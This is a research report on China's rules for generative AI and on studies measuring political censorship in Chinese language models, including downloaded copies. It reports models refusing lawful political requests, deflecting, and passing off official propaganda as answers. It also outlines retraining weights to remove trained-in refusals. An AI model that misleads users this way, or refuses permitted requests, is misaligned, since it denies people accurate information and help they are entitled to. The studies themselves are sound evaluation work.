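State media is often wrong in predictable ways, so a reader in Tehran may discount what the newspapers print about protests and still trust their football results. She can't use the topic to judge when to trust a language model, which may describe a massacre accurately but get a bus route wrong.

How much the model's errors matter also depends on what the user does with the answer. A wrong death toll does little harm if she is only curious, but if she publishes it, officials can use the mistake to discredit everything else she has written.

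## What governments require models to say and refuse

China requires companies to make a chatbot follow the government's political line before they offer it to the public, and it has set tests with pass marks for this. The rules do not appear to cover people who run a model for themselves. They still influence the answers those people get, because the main Chinese developers of open-weight models also run public chatbots and have to train their models to pass the tests.

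### The 2023 Interim Measures

China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven government bodies, including the internet regulator and the police ministry, issued in July 2023. They require anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The banned content includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, "fake and harmful information" and anything that harms the nation's image. Other clauses deal with discrimination, copyright, privacy and accuracy, as AI rules in many countries do.

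The ban on harming the nation's image is vague enough to cover an accurate account of the 1989 killings. Companies have good reason to interpret the ban broadly, because under the Measures they are responsible for a chatbot's answers as if they had produced them. A company that finds illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. If it finds a user breaking the law, it must act against the user, for example with a warning or a suspension, keep the records and report the violation.

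Services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also pass a security assessment and register with the government. That description would almost certainly cover a general chatbot, which will discuss almost anything with anyone. It resembles the criterion that King, Pan and Roberts found censors applying to social media posts, which was their potential to generate collective action.

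Regulators can inspect a company's training data and labelling rules. They can warn it, criticise it publicly, order it to make corrections and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. They can also ask other agencies to use "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules. China blocked ChatGPT before the Measures took effect, so it evidently did not need this power to block foreign services.

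### From training data to registration

The Measures do not specify how well a model has to behave. The numbers are in the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped to draft it, as did a research institute of the police ministry. It lists 31 risks:

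| Category | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or region |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong medical information |

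A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China must check a random sample of a website's content before collecting text from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company cannot use the site. It must sample the text again after collecting it, then filter all of it with keywords, software or human checkers. In the final assessment, people read at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% of them must be clean. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of what it checks must pass.

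The 5% limit applies to a whole source. If 60 of 1,000 pages sampled from a foreign newspaper count as illegal, the engineers have to leave out the entire newspaper, including its football reports and recipes. A user who later removes the model's refusals cannot recover facts that were missing from its training data. The company may train on foreign text but must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, though the standard does not set a ratio.

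During training, the engineers must treat safety as one of the main measures of the model's quality. They can write questions that tend to produce risky answers, train the model on better ones, and test it again. They then prepare three tests:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
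| Questions the model must refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The first bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the eight core-values risks, or 400 in all. The company must update all three banks at least once a month, which lets it add questions about recent events.

The third test stops the company from launching a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all. The test questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The model therefore has to answer some of them without creating any of the 31 risks, and the easiest way to do that is often to repeat the official line.

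Under the standard, a model should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to produce illegal content, and our student's question about 4 June 1989 is neither. But a truthful answer might count as harming the national image. The company can train the model to decline her question or give the official account, and leave the question out of the set that the model must answer, which is used to measure wrongful refusals. According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an analysis by the think tank CEIAS, that set is not public, and the companies most likely write it.

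Whether a model passes depends much more on the choice of questions than on luck. A model that answers acceptably 88% of the time would pass a 1,000-question test with a 90% pass mark only about 3 times in 100. If the company writes easier questions, the same model could pass comfortably.

The company must also put controls on the service around the model. It must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, update it weekly, and screen what users type. It must set a limit on how often a user can enter illegal material before being suspended, and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service.

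Finally, the company registers the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A business whose app only calls a registered model over the internet registers with a local office instead, and must show users the model's name and registration number. Officials in Beijing offer companies individual guidance and have cut the average time for national registration to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

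Companies had registered 1,245 services nationally and 955 apps locally by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals were 611 and 306 in November 2025, so the number of services doubled and the number of apps tripled in about a year. The totals leave out companies that failed or gave up, so they do not show how hard the tests are to pass.

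The standard is formally a recommendation, but CEIAS considers it more than advisory because companies need approval before they can launch. The Georgetown University editors of the standard's English translation are less sure that regulators can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models often.

### How the tests affect downloaded models

The 90% pass mark applies to what the standard calls "model-generated content", meaning the model's output before any further processing. A company therefore cannot pass by letting the model write forbidden answers and then deleting them. Hidden instructions might help, but the surest way to pass is to train the model itself, and that training carries over to downloaded copies.

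A model that barely passes can still give unacceptable answers to up to 100 of 1,000 risky questions. The service layer on the company's website can catch many of these, so even an unaltered downloaded copy may answer somewhat more openly than the hosted chatbot.

The rules do not clearly require a company to publish the same version it tested. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) compares the Measures with an earlier draft, which applied to anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public in China. The final text dropped "develops" and covers only those who serve the public directly. A laboratory that published weights but ran no chatbot might therefore have no duty to test them.

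Most large developers do run chatbots, however, and they are more likely to publish something close to the model they already have than to train a second, uncensored version. Training another version would cost money and might anger the government, for little commercial benefit.

### Models built into phones

Some local models fall under the rules. In July 2026, China's regulator gave its first approvals to generative AI services that run on phones. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) lists seven companies: Apple, Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that three more phone services registered in September and October, and that Apple extended its registration to tablets and laptops in November.

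The standard has separate requirements for services like these. The user must activate the service through an official channel. A security module on the device checks the model's answers against keywords and keeps logs. The company must be able to upload the logs when the device goes online or export them from the device. The company also sends new keywords and security settings whenever the device connects.

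A person who uses such a service on a plane may therefore still encounter a filter and leave a record. If she installs a free program such as Ollama and downloads a model herself, it comes without such a module. Both models run locally, but only the one she installed herself gives her the privacy that Gladstein describes. Most people will probably use whatever comes with their phone.

### Private use, alteration and sharing

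The Interim Measures apply to services offered "to the public". They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) interprets this as excluding research and internal applications. The exemption does not name private individuals, but its list of bodies ends with "etc." A person who runs a model at home is also not offering anyone a service.

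On the wording of the text, the rules seem to apply as follows:

| What a person in China does | Do the Interim Measures apply? |
|---|---|
| Runs a model at home | Apparently not |
| Removes its refusals for her own use | Apparently not |
| Copies the altered model for a friend | Probably not |
| Publishes the altered weights online | Unclear |
| Lets the public question the model on a website | Yes |

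The Measures are hardest to apply to someone who only publishes a model's weights. She may not be providing a service, since she doesn't run the model for anyone else. But the Measures define providers as those who offer generative AI services through programmable interfaces "and other means", which a regulator could interpret to include downloads. It is also unclear who counts as "the public". A student who lets two roommates use the model on her laptop is probably not covered, but a server for a whole university is harder to classify.

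Earlier rules on "deep synthesis", which includes generated text, images and voices, may also apply. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of China's AI regulations, describes how these rules have covered "technical supporters" as well as service providers since January 2023. A person who supplied an altered model for somebody else's app might count as a technical supporter. If the student publishes a forbidden essay, the laws on such essays apply whether or not she used a model to write it.

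A developer can restrict the use of a downloaded model through its licence. According to Geopolitical Monitor, Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan model prohibits uses that violate or disrespect "the social ethics and moral standards of other countries or regions". The article argues that such terms could extend the Communist Party's censorship abroad. The terms might deter a company with lawyers, but Tencent has no obvious way to discover what someone asks the model on a disconnected laptop.

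Regulators enforce the rules on public products. In July 2026, the CAC reported that the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026). These totals cover only public products, so they don't show whether the police have ever punished anyone for running, altering or privately sharing a model.

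The police can use other laws against people the Interim Measures don't cover, but the government has not created an obvious way to regulate the output of a model that someone runs locally. It relies on companies to censor models before people download them, which works only for companies it can regulate.

### China's policy on open release in 2026

Chinese leaders have publicly supported open models. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as an endorsement of open weights regardless of the risk. Webster disagrees, because Xi's next point was about making AI secure and controllable. He adds that the phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 government plan that predates modern language models. He thinks the government wants both openness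 and control but has not settled how to balance them.

Three months later, the Chinese government proposed new export controls. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) would add 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or need permission to export. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry took public comments until 15 November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October and must do so until the revised list takes effect.

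The proposal does not cover technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, so the government has the most influence over a model before its developer first publishes it.

*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarises a post explaining the catalogue by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The catalogue sets thresholds for large models of more than 10^26 computing operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the top ten in the world. Separate provisions would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. It would also be illegal to export agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

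The thresholds are far above anything that runs on a laptop. A common rule of thumb for the computing needed to train a model is

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × pieces of text in training

A model with 27 billion parameters would have to train on roughly 600 trillion pieces of text to reach the limit (10^26 ÷ (6 × 27 billion)). Developers have typically reported using tens of trillions. The data provisions could still affect a small model, but a developer could avoid them by choosing other training text.

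The policy does not ban developers from publishing weights, even for the largest models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the draft offers automatic licences for open-source releases and does not restrict foreign use of Chinese websites and apps. Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed registration by 22 October and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment.

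The published criteria cover computing power, size, capability, data and sensitive uses, but not political content. The main items on the registration form are the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. A company does not have to report how its model answers questions about Tiananmen Square. The government may see no need to ask, since a model behind a public Chinese chatbot has already gone through the domestic tests.

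Like Webster, Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy, thinks other dangers could lead to tighter rules. He told Shen (2026) that China might stop open releases once models posed serious cyber and biological risks. That could leave dissidents with fewer powerful new models, even if officials had not considered dissidents when making the decision.

The export rules affect people inside China only indirectly, because a download from ModelScope to a laptop in Chengdu is not an export. But if a company decided that foreign release was too much trouble and kept its weights private, Chinese users would lose access too.

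### Rules in other countries

Other governments may have less need for a detailed test like China's, because their existing laws on speech already apply to companies that run chatbots. Since 2022, Russia has punished people for "discrediting" its armed forces, so a Russian company has an obvious reason to keep its chatbot from discussing the war in Ukraine, even if no rule about models requires it. In July 2026, the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, also passed a bill to regulate AI, according to Merits & Tree.

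Iran's 2009 computer crimes law makes it an offence to spread falsehoods online in order to disturb public opinion. Prosecutors can use it against a person who publishes text from a local model, just as if she had written it herself.

Vietnam passed a general AI law in December 2025, and it took effect the following March. It prohibits using AI to create or spread fake content that could seriously harm national security or public order. Because the ban covers use as well as supply, it may apply more directly to a person running a local model than China's Interim Measures do. Officials would still have to consider the content fake and harmful, so asking a model a private question about history would not clearly break the law.

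The United States also has a rule about the politics of models, but it applies only to what the federal government buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order does not restrict what anyone may publish, download or run.

The order could still affect local models indirectly. A developer that wants federal business may find it cheaper to change one model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government, and it may then publish the weights. Chinese developers have a similar reason to publish the model they trained for the CAC's tests. An American company that ignores the order loses only the federal government as a customer, so it faces much less pressure than a Chinese company, which can't offer its model to the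 public at home if it fails the tests.

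## Political refusals in downloaded models

A person who downloads a Chinese model avoids the company's filters, but some censorship usually remains because the developer has trained it into the weights. The amount varies with the model, the subject and the language of the question. The user may not notice it, because a *political refusal* (a failure to answer a political question) is often a stock official answer with no apology or warning.

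### Filters that stay on the company's servers

When a hosted Chinese chatbot fails to answer, its user can't easily tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the answer. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by recording the traffic between their own browser and five services. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. They asked each service all 240 versions five times in March 2025.

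Browsers decrypt a server's response before displaying it, so the researchers could compare what the server sent with what the page showed. When they asked Alibaba's Qwen who leads China, the server sent a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, but a filter replaced it on the page with a warning about inappropriate content. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi (a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) also sent error codes when a filter intervened, whereas a refusal generated by the model arrives as ordinary text without such a code.

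| Service | Questions a filter blocked at least once, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 |
| Kimi | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 88 |
| Qwen | 62 |
| Doubao | 14 |

These figures leave out refusals by the models, so Doubao, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, may be more restrictive than it appears. Four of the services blocked the same questions every time. Filters on answers were erratic. Of the 349 questions that had an answer blocked, only 29 had it blocked in all five attempts, probably because the model words its answer differently each time and the filter depends on the wording.

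The published versions of these models come without the filters. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested their own copy of QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model small enough to run on a good desktop computer. It clearly refused only 13 of about 10,000 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects. The same model was much more restricted on Alibaba's website.

Other companies also host open-weight models, with or without filters of their own. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that, in a nonpolitical test, three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the drinks company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Some other Chinese models refused nothing, but the researchers had reached them through intermediaries, which can hide a developer's filter. They concluded that a model's refusal rate reflects both the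 model and how it is accessed. Most studies of Chinese models test hosted copies, so they may overstate the refusals a local user would encounter.

### What DeepSeek's weights contain

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was the first model that Naseh and colleagues knew of whose political censorship survived when people ran it privately. They built a collection of questions to study it, in four steps:

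1. They took 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, which the news site China Digital Times had archived, and used them to define 96 sensitive topics.
2. They had GPT-4o write 1,164 questions on these topics, and searched two collections of about 85 million posts each, from Twitter and Reddit, for questions that people had asked.
3. They dropped every question that any of three other models treated as unsafe. A refusal by R1 could then not be ordinary caution about, say, explosives.
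4. They put the rest to R1 and kept only those it censored, about 10,030 in all.

The 10,030 questions therefore don't measure how often R1 censors, because the researchers discarded every question it answered. For a fairer comparison, they had another model write 30 new questions on each topic. R1 censored all 30 on 66 of the 96 topics, and more than 90% on 86 of them. It censored least on the Great Leap Forward, but still censored two-thirds of those questions.

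R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step when it censored a question. In 97.3% of these cases it gave a stock answer with a positive message about China. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had always been Chinese territory and that reunification would surely come. It openly refused in only 2.7% of cases, so a test that counted only open refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

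The censorship applied mainly to direct questions. When the researchers had R1 summarise or translate the deleted articles, they saw none. Our student could probably use R1 to translate a banned essay about 1989, even if it would not answer her questions about what happened that year.

R1 is too large to run on a laptop because it has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek also published six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which it made by *distillation*, training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1. When asked 10,030 questions in English, the smaller models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them, while DeepSeek's general-purpose V3 censored about 13%.

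Small models can learn censorship. Naseh and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The new model censored 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, and its maths and science scores hardly fell. When the added examples all used the same open refusal, ten were enough to produce a censorship rate of 98.5%. The distilled models' openness in English therefore probably reflects the examples DeepSeek happened to use. Another developer could censor a laptop-sized model at very little cost.

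### Which requests the models refuse

To find out how often Chinese models fail on political questions in general, researchers need a list that they have not chosen by the models' answers. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), used 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events that censors had removed from social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They put each question to most of the models in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, the refusal rates were:

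| Model | Year tested | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0 to 2.8% |

The Chinese models' answers were also shorter, even after the researchers excluded refusals. DeepSeek had the highest share of completely wrong answers, at about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. Some of these answers disputed the question, and others left out the main point. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu accept that the models may have made up some wrong answers because they had learned little about the subject.

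Seven of the nine models date from 2023, and hardly anyone would choose them now. Pan and Xu also queried the models through APIs rather than running local copies, so filters may account for some of the refusals.

Liu and colleagues tested newer models and looked at what it is about a political request that leads to a refusal. They wrote 216 requests on 18 policy topics, such as pensions and press rules. Each request came in three versions, set in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Some asked for help organising other people, for example in a petition or a strike, and others only for help with research or writing. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. All the activities were peaceful and lawful. The refusal rates in English were:

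| Models | Set in China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers named Chinese cities instead, it declined and pointed to official channels.

The kind of activity mattered too. Across all three settings, the four Chinese models refused as follows:

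| | Research or writing | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The refusal rate rose by about 27 percentage points when a request involved organising people, and by 15 when it involved opposing the government. The Chinese models also refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people in favour of the government. This resembles what King, Pan and Roberts found on Chinese social media, where censors removed posts about collective action whether they supported or opposed the government. Organising raised refusals by only 8 points when the activity was not political, so organising in itself explains little of the effect.

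But the models were less selective than the human censors in those earlier studies. They refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. Three of the four could distinguish such criticism from attempts to organise people, correctly labelling it as non-mobilising about 95% of the time when the researchers asked them only to classify the requests. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify some of the requests.

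These results are discouraging for Gladstein's dissident, who wants a model to help plan a protest. The two small open-weight models, the American Llama-3.1-8B and the Chinese Qwen2.5-7B, are the closest to what she could run. Together they refused 49% of requests to organise but only 6% of the others, and the combined figures do not show how often each one refused. All the real foreign settings were democracies, so the experiment cannot show whether the models are sensitive to China in particular or to authoritarian countries in general.

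Questions about other countries can set off the same behaviour. In April 2026, CEIAS sent four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and about Taiwan. On politically sensitive subjects, Kimi K2.5 switched to Chinese official messages in about a third of its English answers, and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon moved on to peaceful development under the Communist Party's leadership. The subject of the question mattered much more than the country's relations with China. The models mostly gave normal answers to questions about food and geography, except for Taiwan, where even a question about the national cuisine could produce a statement that the island belongs to China.

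Iran was one of the 36 countries, so a person in Tehran who asks a Chinese model about press freedom at home might get Beijing's views on non-interference, although no Iranian official helped train it. CEIAS queried the models through OpenRouter, which passes questions to various hosting companies, and does not know whether local copies would behave the same way. It also asked each question only once in each language and used Claude to score the answers.

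### Asking in Chinese or in English

CEIAS repeated its questions in Mandarin. On the ten most sensitive subjects, the share of answers in which material about China displaced much or all of what the question asked for was:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 (397 billion parameters) | about 14% | about 14% |

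*CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published by the US agency NIST, found a similar gap in an earlier Kimi model. The model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

These evaluations don't establish what local copies do in Chinese. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, worked with published weights, and most of his models would fit on a laptop. Human reviewers read 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models and could put an answer in more than one category:

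| Model | Accurate | Party propaganda | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 3% | 94% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 7B | 0% | 78% | 41% |
| GLM-4-9B (Z.ai) | 88% | 0% | 3% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 34% | 9% | 59% |

The DeepSeek model is one of the six that Naseh and colleagues found almost free of censorship, but they tested the distilled models only in English. A user who chose one because of that result and then questioned it in Chinese would get mostly propaganda.

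Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, an American model, did not solve her problem either, since it evaded more than half the questions. It has only 3.8 billion parameters, so it may lack the information to answer or write Chinese too poorly. Z.ai's model did far better than Alibaba's or Microsoft's, which suggests that country of origin is a poor guide to how any one model will answer.

Pan and Xu found a smaller effect of language. All their models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. However, they counted refusals, and Chinese models seem to refuse less openly in Chinese. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, deflections, such as vague advice to use official channels, made up 23% of the Chinese models' answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting only open refusals would have made the models look more helpful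 in Chinese than in English.

Naseh and colleagues selected questions that R1 censored in English, then tested them in translation. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Persian. Because of how the questions were selected, the rate could only stay the same or fall in another language, so the lower rates don't show that R1 is an exception, stricter in English than in Chinese.

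### Whether law, data or company choice is the cause

China's rules require a chatbot to pass political tests before its launch, which may explain these refusals. The studies are consistent with that explanation but cannot prove it, because Chinese and American models also differ in their training text, engineers and customers.

Pan and Xu offer two pieces of evidence that the law matters. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general difference in quality cannot fully explain it. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 Interim Measures took effect, also refused far less than the others. But one model is weak evidence, particularly since ChatGLM's academic origins may have made its developers more open.

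Training text could also produce a slant without government instruction, because censors have removed so much from the Chinese internet. But missing text cannot easily explain why a model gives the facts in one language and withholds them in another. Frank found that GLM-Z1, another Z.ai model, accurately answered 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen Square, but refused to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese. The facts were evidently in its weights, though it may still have picked up its habits in Chinese from the Chinese text it was trained on.

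Companies must also have some choice in how their models answer political questions. Alibaba and Z.ai both run public chatbots under the same rules, yet reviewers found propaganda in 94% of one company's answers and in none of the other's. Either the rules give companies considerable discretion, or companies do not always publish the model they tested.

American companies face no such rules, but their models refused 23% of Liu and colleagues' requests set in China and almost none of those set elsewhere. The models may have treated organising in China as dangerous for the user. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to distinguish such caution from censorship in seven models, including American and European open-weight ones. They replaced each sensitive request with a harmless question about whether the model could discuss the subject,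 and counted a refusal of that question as censorship. Most of the models refused some of these questions. This shows that they avoid certain subjects, but the cause could be clumsy safety training rather than political pressure.

Even the claim that Chinese models are especially reluctant about politics is hard to establish with only eight models. Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity, and found that the refusal gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider for the political ones. But when they reassigned the models to the two countries in every possible way, about 24% of the arrangements produced a difference at least that large. The difference also disappeared when they left out two permissive American models. Comparing identical requests set in different countries gives much stronger evidence, because each model serves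 as its own control.

Researchers could narrow the possible causes of a refusal by comparing a developer's raw model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, with the finished version. If the raw model accurately completed a text about 1989 but the assistant refused to discuss the subject, the later training would be responsible. Researchers would still need internal evidence to know whether the company was obeying an official, guessing what officials wanted, or following its own preferences.

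### Whether refusals are rising or falling

Open refusals have fallen in at least one family of small Chinese models, while official messages have not. Frank put 16 sensitive questions in Chinese to four Qwen models and had Google's Gemini rate the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda):

| Model | Released | Open refusals | Average rating of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
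| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

On similar questions about Western countries, all four scored close to 1. Sixteen questions are too few to measure a refusal rate well, since a model that refused one question in six would still have about a 5% chance of refusing none. Two of the last model's answers were so short and formulaic that Gemini labelled them refusals. Gemini's labels are also harsher than a human reader's. In a related task, it labelled 43 answers evasive, and a human reader agreed about only 14. The finding of high propaganda levels is fairly secure, because human reviewers also found high levels in the oldest of these models, but the rise from 4.33 to 5 may not be real.

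CEIAS found much less official messaging in the large Qwen 3.5 model than Frank found in the small ones. But CEIAS mostly asked about countries other than China, while Frank asked about China, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

The larger models of mid-2026 still treat criticism of China differently from harmless claims. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether 19 models will comply with requests based on various political claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests based on harmless claims but only 18% of those based on claims critical of China, the largest drop of any model. The drop was 55 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 64 for Kimi K3. For ten models it was less than 10 points, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the claims were critical of China.

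Someone who ran Kimi K3 from its weights might see a drop smaller than 64 points, because Moonshot's service blocked 55 of the 200 requests critical of China (27.5%) before the model could respond. The drop from the weights alone would be between 36.5 points (64 − 27.5), if the model would have complied with all 55 requests, and 64 points, if it would have refused them all.

Apparent changes from one model to the next can come from the test itself. Frank also screened 46 models by comparing their answers about China with their answers about matched Western subjects. Kimi K2 seemed to censor answers about China 88 points more than answers about the West when the test had eight questions of each kind, but the gap shrank to 9 points with 32 of each. In the larger test, 29 of the 38 models with usable results showed little or no difference, including Meta's Llama 4 and Mistral Medium from France.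 Amazon's Nova was the one Western model with a large gap, 38 points, and Frank could only guess at the reason.

A trend would be much easier to see if someone asked each new release the same questions in Chinese, running the model from its published weights. The laptop-sized Qwen models in Frank's study date from February 2026, and Alibaba has since released Qwen3.8 and Qwen4. For now, a new model's willingness to answer is only weak evidence that it will give a truthful account of 1989.

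### Which models people download

Most people will probably keep the first model that works on their computer, so the popularity of each model determines the answers most local users get. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, a summary of an American government evaluation. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the government's own announcement, also describes a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. The evaluators found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models.

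American open-weight models can be at least as popular as Chinese ones. NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in its first month, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. So gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1.

However, Hugging Face's download counts are a poor guide to which models people run under censorship. China blocks the site, and the counts leave out downloads from ModelScope and copies shared on memory sticks. They also include automated downloads by companies and can count the same person many times. There is no reliable breakdown of models by country of origin for users in China and Iran, whose choices matter most here.

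People in China who run a model locally very likely default to a Chinese one from ModelScope. These tests found the most propaganda in Chinese models' answers to questions in Chinese. Users could get better answers from a more open Chinese model or by asking in English, but they would first have to suspect that something was missing. They have little reason to suspect this when the model gives an official answer in fluent Chinese, much like what they learned at school.

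## What remains after political refusals are removed

Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to answer political questions that its developer trained it to avoid. Our student in China does not have to do this herself, because people often publish the models they retrain. Retraining works best on facts that the original model learned but would not state. It cannot recover facts that the original training text left out, and it may leave an official slant in answers that nobody thought to check.

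### Facts a model withholds and facts it never learned

A model withholds a fact if the fact is in its weights but later training has made another answer more probable. Suppose a student asks in Chinese what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989, and the model gives an official statement a probability of 95% and an accurate account 4%. Further training on accurate answers can make the accurate account the more probable one. The trainer does not have to supply every detail, because the model has already learned many of them.

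Chinese models seem to withhold facts. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) got a version of DeepSeek's R1 to describe the Tiananmen protests in detail, although it normally declined to discuss them. Similarly, GLM-Z1 answered questions about Tiananmen accurately in English but refused them in Chinese.

Other facts may never have been in the training data. Chinese developers must exclude any website with too much banned content, and an excluded site may have been the only one that named a villager who died in custody. If someone retrains the model to answer questions about the case, it will probably produce a false name, as small models do when asked about obscure judges. A student asking about the case would have been better off with the refusal, because she could at least have inferred from it that the subject was sensitive.

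An outsider often can't tell whether a model that gives a false answer is withholding the fact or never learned it. In Pan and Xu's study, a model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist, which could be either kind of failure.

A model may also have learned mostly the official account of an event, in which case it will repeat that account once it stops refusing. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against imagining a neutral model underneath the censorship. Training a model to refuse changes the same weights that hold its knowledge, and the original training text had omissions and biases. Lin describes the censorship in R1 as "partly editable".

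### Perplexity's retrained version of R1

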